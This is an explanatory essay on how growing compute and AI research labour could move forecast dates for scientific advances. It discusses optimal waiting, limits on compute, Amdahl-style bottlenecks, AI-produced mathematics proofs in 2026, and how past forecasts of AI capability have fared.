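Growing compute can also change when a project should begin. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out the simplest case in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-serious paper that they said took two days to write. An astronomer has enough money to buy one computer, and the speed available at that price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take N months on today's machine finishes after

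s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months if the astronomer waits s months before buying. Waiting one month at the outset saves about N/26 months of computing, so it helps only if the calculation would take more than 26 months. For longer calculations, the best delay is 26 × ln(N/26) months, and the computer then always runs for 26 months. An astronomer with a 41-month calculation should take a year off, buy a machine, and finish about three months sooner than by starting immediately.

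For a calculation that would take a century on today's computer, the best plan is to wait 8.3 years, start on a new computer, and finish 10.5 years from now. By the schedule formula, an astronomer who could always rent the newest computer would finish in 8.3 years, within three weeks of the day the astronomer who waited would start. Waiting helps only if the calculation has to stay on the computer it starts on. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for waiting and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

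Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to starships. A crew that leaves too early may arrive after people who left later in a faster ship, so everyone has an incentive to keep waiting. The blog Centauri Dreams describes an example in which a ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second would take 12,000 years to reach Barnard's Star, six light years away. If the speed of ships doubles every century, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the journey would take 145 years, according to the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). Anyone who left after that would arrive later, because the extra speed would no longer make up for the wait.

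Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used a faster historical trend, in which top speeds doubled about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. On that trend, a crew facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive after 55 years in total, while a crew facing a journey of less than 22 years should leave at once. Heller also corrected for the speed of light, since a ship's speed cannot keep doubling as it approaches that limit.

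All of these calculations treat technical progress as something that happens while the traveller or astronomer waits. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that progress also depends on people who don't wait. In 1982 he had run a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine, and by the time of the discussion a $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. But he would have learned nothing in 1982 without writing and testing the program, and if every customer had waited, nobody would have paid for the faster machines. Kennedy also thought it irrational to delay a launch in the hope of a breakthrough, and noted that leaving earlier may turn out better if growth slows.

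Forecasts can fail in the same way. If a forecaster bases the date of an advance on when a project already under way with fixed equipment will finish, that date may be too late even if the project finishes on schedule, because a group that starts years later may reach the result first.

### How long compute can keep growing

Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. The largest runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and on that trend they will reach nine months around 2027, with an uncertainty interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, AI developers can maintain that growth only by adding chips faster.

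The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate for training compute. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies can outpace the market for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but eventually their growth must slow to that of total production. If the largest run used 2 per cent of a year's new chips, and its share doubled every year, it would need all of them in less than six years.

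Spending also limits growth in compute. Epoch puts investment in AI computing at nearly $1 trillion a year. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year, spending must rise about 1.7-fold a year for compute to keep growing 2.5-fold. Annual spending would then reach nearly $13 trillion in five years, roughly a tenth of current world output. This could happen only if AI had begun to earn enormous returns.

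Electricity is scarcer still for a single run. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) puts the largest in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Suppose that the largest run uses a whole site of this size and that chips do 1.5 times as much work per unit of electricity each year. If the run's compute grew fivefold each year without the run getting longer, it would need nearly 400 gigawatts after five years, which is most of the average electricity use of the United States. Developers can spread a run across several sites, but the total power needed would be the same.

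Fivefold growth in the largest runs will therefore probably end by about 2030, while total computing power could grow 2.5-fold a year for somewhat longer. Even after spending levels off, better chips and algorithms would keep lowering the cost of AI work. The fourfold yearly fall in cost that Genewein and colleagues describe does not depend on rising investment, though Cunningham and colleagues caution that past algorithmic progress has relied on growing compute.

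If compute can shorten a schedule, an end to its growth in 2030 would come too late to make much difference. A programme that would take a hundred years at constant effort would take 4.9 years if effort grew 2.5-fold a year throughout, and 5.5 years if that growth stopped after four years. Limits on compute matter much more if difficulty rises steeply, because progress then depends on effort continuing to grow.

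### Which calendar forecasts are exposed

A forecast date is most likely to be too late when it is distant, most of the remaining work is reasoning or calculation, and the forecaster assumed that people would do that work at roughly today's pace. A prediction that mathematicians will settle some conjecture by 2100 meets all three conditions, as does a prediction about software if people can check the result on a computer. If such a date is wrong, it could be off by most of the time between the forecast and that date.

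The fusion forecast meets the first and third conditions but only part of the second. If AI could do all of the work from 2035, starting with as much effort as today's researchers provide and growing 2.5-fold a year, the remaining 25 years of work would take three and a half years. But fusion researchers must also build reactors and expose materials to neutrons, and some of these steps take a fixed time no matter how much thinking is available. If these fixed steps take up ten of the 25 years and must happen one after another, fusion cannot arrive before 2045.

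The income forecast for 2150 depends on a long-run growth rate, which in Bloom and colleagues' model depends on how fast research effort grows. If AI raised the growth rate for even a few decades, the forecast could be too low by a large factor, even though it contains no research programme that could finish early.

Compute has no effect on forecasts whose dates depend on physical motion or the passage of time. Halley's Comet will return in 2061, and a child born in 2026 will turn 34 in 2060, if still alive. Forecasts for the next year or two are also fairly safe, because compute has little time to grow.

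Forecasts that already extrapolate an exponential trend may err in the opposite direction. Anyone who expects the capabilities index to keep gaining 14 points a year assumes that its inputs will keep multiplying. By Cunningham and colleagues' relation, fivefold annual growth in training compute contributes about 10 points a year, and 2.5-fold growth would contribute about 6. If compute growth slowed to that rate, advances would arrive later than forecast unless algorithms improved fast enough to make up the difference.

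## How much AI could speed up science, and what would limit it

Extra computing power makes a scientific advance happen sooner only if the remaining work is thinking that AI can do. According to two well-known forecasts, enough of science is this kind of work that AI could fit many decades of progress into about ten years. Critics of these forecasts often accept that AI will do a great deal of thinking, but expect something else to limit progress.

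### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to take over human research would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They note that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, and they find two sources of growth. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. A million tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a million tokens from a better model cost $0.04. The supply of chips for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year.

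Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year. That is growth of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate of 4 per cent. The 600 is a ratio of growth rates, so it does not mean that science would go 600 times faster.

Such growth makes little difference while AI does only a small part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match the whole human research effort within two decades, and perhaps within one. To estimate progress after that point, they use a model like Jones's, which allows for rising difficulty and duplicated work. In this model, a century of progress in a decade requires total effort to grow about 600-fold (matching the earlier figure only by coincidence), nearly doubling every year. With Bloom and colleagues' figures and effort doubling every year, the schedule formula gave a similar time of 11.3 years.

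MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario exceeds this requirement. In it, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI does not speed up its own development. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model, that amounts to more than three hundred years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they then raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, which is about a thousandth of the growth in the scenario.

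By 2026 one of their inputs, the rate at which costs fall, looked less certain. If costs fall only fourfold a year, the minimum that Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI research effort would grow tenfold a year instead of 25-fold. That is still twice the rate in the conservative scenario, so the conclusion hardly depends on this input. It depends much more on the allowance for experiments, which is an assumption rather than an estimate. A 10,000-fold increase in thinking would not shorten an experiment that has to run for five years.

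### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a narrower forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes his prediction that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of human progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He observed that very few researchers make most of the important discoveries in biology, often several each. This suggests that discovery depends more on skill than on luck, so a large supply of skill should produce many more discoveries.

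Amodei's essay lists five things that can hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that the forecast already allows for animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials, which software cannot replace with reasoning.

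Amodei has kept to a similar timetable since. In a later essay, quoted in skybrian-links' *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but might also be considerably further off. By his account, then, the five to ten years had not yet begun, so nothing that has happened in biology so far directly tests his forecast.

### Serial bottlenecks

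A serial bottleneck is a step in research that takes a fixed time however much thinking is available. Let s be the share of a project's time that such steps take up, and suppose AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up a program only a little if much of it has to run in sequence.

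In a ten-year drug programme with seven years of trials in patients, an AI that did the rest of the work 100 times faster would cut that work from three years to eleven days. The programme would still last 7.03 years, so the overall speedup, S, would be only 1.4. An infinitely fast AI would save another eleven days.

| Share of time that is fixed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
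|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (the drug programme) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 40% (fusion, if 10 of 25 years are fixed) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula gives the time one project takes, not how many projects can run at once. If AI designed a thousand drugs and companies tested them all at once, all the trials would finish in about seven years. But if each generation of drugs depends on the results of the previous trials, ten generations would still take about seventy years, compared with a century now. Running trials in parallel increases how much can be done in a decade but doesn't shorten a seven-year trial to one year. This may be why Amodei was open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one.

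### Whether AI could shorten the trials

The seven years that clinical trials take could be shortened, because much of that time goes to finding patients, waiting between phases and testing drugs that turn out not to work.

Better candidates would probably help most. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Suppose a company tests one drug at a time, each attempt takes ten years, and one in ten succeeds. It will wait a century on average for a success. If AI raised the success rate to one in two and cut each attempt to 7.03 years, the average wait would be 14 years, a sevenfold speed-up without any change to the trials. (Many drugs fail early, so the real waits are shorter, but the gain from avoiding failures is still large.)

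Drugs that work better also need smaller trials. Amodei argued that trials are slow partly because they have to evaluate drugs with small or ambiguous effects. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial with two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, while 0.6 requires about 45. If doctors enrol 20 patients a month, the first trial takes 40 months to fill and the second takes four and a half. However, a trial that measures survival after five years must still follow its last patient for five years.

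MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace some physical experiments, including in pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. They also expect AI to learn more from existing data. For example, AI might find in old trial records that a blood test after three months reliably predicts health after five years, and later trials could then stop at three months. But researchers first have to establish the connection in patients, and it may not hold for a new kind of drug. Existing records also can't show a new treatment's side effects after ten years, because nobody has taken it for that long.

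Trials can also share patients and overlap. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial tested several Covid treatments against a common comparison group, and found within about a hundred days that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths. It was quick because hospitals were full of patients and most of the relevant deaths occurred within a month. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs take longer because patients are harder to recruit and the disease progresses slowly.

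Finally, governments could change the rules. For example, a regulator might approve a drug after a short trial and require the company to monitor patients afterwards. Patients would get the drug sooner, but doctors wouldn't learn about its long-term effects any earlier. How much risk to accept for earlier access is a political decision that faster thinking does not settle.

If these changes together cut trials from seven years to two, the drug programme would take about two years, and the speed-up would rise from 1.4 times to 4.9 times. The tenfold rate in Amodei's forecast would require trials of less than a year, unless most of the gain came from running more programmes at once.

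### Weak links

Jones made a related argument about whole economies in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011). He compared production to a chain, in which plenty of one input cannot make up for a failure in another. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that growth may depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve, even if machines do almost everything.

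MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set the pace. They write that a century of development could happen in a decade, even with no advance in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough.

The disagreement is largely about which kind of average to use. Suppose half of all research goes 100 times faster and half does not speed up. The ordinary average is a 50-fold speed-up. But if every useful product needs both halves, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one-half, output only doubles. (At that elasticity, the weak-link calculation is the same as the serial-bottleneck formula, where s is the share of the input that did not improve.) The ordinary average is suitable for counting discoveries across all fields. Jones's argument is a better guide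 to when a particular drug or power plant will arrive, and most calendar forecasts are about particular things.

People can also improve the part of research that limits progress. Once thinking is cheap, a laboratory can spend nearly all its money on experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the most useful ones, and that robots might later carry them out. Researchers would then run more experiments and learn more from each one, but this would do less to shorten experiments that depend on slow biological processes, such as aging in mice.

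### Mathematics

Pure mathematics needs hardly any equipment and no patients, so it should be among the first sciences to speed up, and it did speed up in 2026. In May, an OpenAI language model became the first to resolve a fairly famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Over the next six months, AI companies announced solutions to two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and to half of a third problem.

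Many of these results come with a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the conclusion matches what they meant to prove, and the check does not help them understand the argument.

The first prize problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that a smooth flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians it spoke to believed the 166-page proof to be technically correct but had learned very little from it. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean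 code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The result is also weak evidence of how much time AI saved, because human mathematicians were already close to a solution. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, announced a stronger solution on 20 November. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported it shortly afterwards.

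On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, the model answered about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until others can replicate it with the released model.

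Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one invalidated its argument and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some unverified proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

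Another OpenAI result shows more clearly what extra research labour can do. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof of the first part. A committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, though its members did not claim to fully understand the proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no earlier work to build on for the second part and guesses that a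 solution is "pretty far off".

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the most famous of the problems. It states that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how much the number of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. It has been checked more rigorously than any of the other results. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

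Understanding the proof will take much longer than finding or checking it. Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and he says he has not yet mastered the mathematics around it. The Clay rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute called the announcement historic but expected the journey to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It had not yet decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

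These results support MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation that fields that advance by reasoning alone would speed up most. They are weaker evidence that AI produces new ideas other researchers can use. Mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics. Understanding AI notes that the Riemann proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains one. AI companies also choose which successes to announce, and OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve.

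### Biology, AI research and software

The evidence from laboratory biology is much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with help from language models or with only the internet. In the model group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but that could also be chance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a harm) to 2.6. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what an expert laboratory can do with the models of late 2026. Its results fit the idea that successful experiments depend on more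 than written advice.

A more impressive claim is in dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, much of the discovery depended on its work, and the case doesn't show how long Claude would have needed without that work.

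AI research mostly happens on computers, but people still have to judge which results are worth having. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. In both case studies, the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better, but these results add to doubts about measuring research progress by lines of code.

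Software provides a larger sample. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The serial-bottleneck formula offers one explanation. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding must have been about 36 per cent of the work that goes into a release. The rest might consist of deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. On these figures, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent. Another possible explanation is that programmers with AI write more code for the same result. The formula also assumes that AI leaves the other work unchanged, but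 a tool that could review code as well as write it would shrink the bottleneck.

### The argument that AI could slow science

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) that producing papers faster might even do harm. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by the measures they consider. Producing more will not help if something else limits progress. They compare it to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

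In their view, scientific progress is limited largely by human understanding and the way science rewards people. Researchers receive credit for publishing, so they choose safe topics and produce more papers than their colleagues can absorb. AI makes this easier. It can also make accurate predictions from a bad theory, which removes a reason to look for a better one. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe improved their predictions for centuries by adding more circles to the planets' paths. With modern machine learning, they could have continued for much longer.

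OpenAI's October release created the kind of queue they describe. At three hours each, 372 results amount to about 1,100 hours of computing. If a specialist needed a week to check each of the 722 manuscripts, one person would need about fourteen years to check them all. Checking also takes mathematicians away from their own research. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, one of which had a Lean proof.

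However, AI can also help with the checking. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that computers verified the Riemann proof within a day, and that one team soon cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*, AI also helped people find possible problems in a rival proof that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. If AI systems do most of the research, they might build on results that no person has understood.

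The historical argument also has a weakness. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, progress would have been even slower without the extra research. Both causes may contribute, and we can't tell them apart from the growth in papers alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing where false results are easy to produce and hard to detect. Mathematicians can now reliably reject false proofs once someone has translated them into Lean. Most of medicine, psychology and economics has no comparable check, and a flood of plausible papers in those fields could easily waste more time than AI saves.

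### Which sciences could move fastest

Mathematics and theoretical computer science should move fastest, because almost none of their work takes a fixed time and a computer can check the result. In both fields, problems with a known approach, like Balaban's, will probably be solved before problems that require a new idea. Algorithm design should be close behind, because a program can be tested in seconds. The reasoning in theoretical physics can also speed up, but a mathematically sound theory may still be false, and finding out can require a new telescope or particle accelerator.

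Sciences with quick, cheap experiments come next. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, so a robotic laboratory could run through many generations in a week and give AI a steady supply of data. Chemistry and much of materials science can also supply data quickly when the property of interest shows up immediately. A material that has to survive thirty years inside a reactor is harder to test, though researchers can sometimes speed up the damage and extrapolate.

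Clinical medicine would speed up unevenly. A trial can show within weeks that a treatment for an acute infection works, but may take decades to show that a drug that slows ageing extends life. AI could allow a trial of such a drug to start many years earlier, yet barely change a forecast of its result.

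## Which advances came earlier than forecast and which came later

If AI speeds up progress, many advances should have come earlier than predicted by forecasters who expected ordinary progress, especially in work that people can do and check on a computer. Enough forecast dates have now passed to test this. Most of these forecasts are about AI's own abilities, so they are better evidence of when AI might be able to do research than of how fast fusion or medicine would then advance.

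### Mathematics and programming

In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by 2025. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Language models also did better than expected on three written tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long passages. On average, the experts had given these four results a probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The superforecasters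 therefore did worse than the experts on these AI questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate over the full set.

Forecasters three years later had seen much more progress and still expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts he had made from August 2025 on another of the institute's panels. He had predicted that AI would solve 23 per cent of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve 60 per cent or more of the test's hard problems by 2030.

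Todd also forecast scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. He expected 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Progress was even faster on Tier 4, the hardest set. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system scored about 5 per cent in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent fourteen months later. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum to tell strong systems apart. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because between them Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But errors on that scale cannot explain the 5 per cent score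 in 2025.

Forecasts about unsolved problems were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. If the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 stands, that estimate was about 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

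Other forecasters expected advances too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, a scorecard of public forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which none did. Forecasts made at 60 per cent should fail four times in ten, so this one failure is little evidence about his judgement. The scorecard also marks as mostly false Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Todd concludes that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

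Whether progress looks early depends on whose forecast one uses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Best score, end of 2024 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
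|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the one clear shortfall, on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved the benchmark's other 418 would score about 84 per cent.

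Forecasters who underestimated the pace of progress had often misjudged a single trend. Todd says his early forecasts fell halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster one that began in 2024, because he couldn't tell which would last. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines had a similar weakness, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander that a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted. Alexander found that Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computing quite well, but had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate would make algorithms 3.7 times as efficient and the second 243 times.

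### METR's task lengths

METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a system completes in half its attempts, has also grown faster than most people expected. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to three hours for GPT-5 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR also publishes a stricter version that requires success in 80 per cent of attempts. Most members of Todd's panel expected this version to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

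METR's recent time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. To locate a system's limit, METR needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it completes. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR gives no precise figures above that level. A forecast that some model will reach 40 hours by a particular date may therefore be impossible to grade until METR has longer tasks.

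The measured horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80 per cent figure is more relevant to someone who needs dependable work.

Even the stricter figure may be a poor measure of what AI can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026 about how their own staff use AI. He found that AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google with an 80 per cent success rate. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from benchmark scores gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

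Part of this gap arises because METR measures human time using a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for that would still leave a gap of three or four times, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work, where tasks depend on one another and nobody has written down what counts as success. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave a related reason for relying less on time horizons. They could not say what horizon would correspond to an AI that replaces a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

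### AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence during 2027. The scenario includes many figures for specific dates, so its authors could grade it as those dates passed.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. This figure averages over categories of prediction. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 per cent, but seven of the fifteen concern compute, which the AI Futures Project considers less informative. At 65 per cent of the pace, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, so superintelligence would come in mid-2029.

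The accuracy of individual forecasts varied widely around the average. The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion by October, four months later than its fictional counterpart. Its annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research, which the rest of the scenario depends on.

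They also revised their own dates. At the end of 2025, their model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Eleven months later they moved their dates much earlier, mainly because of a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI probably caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance. Other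 specialists had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

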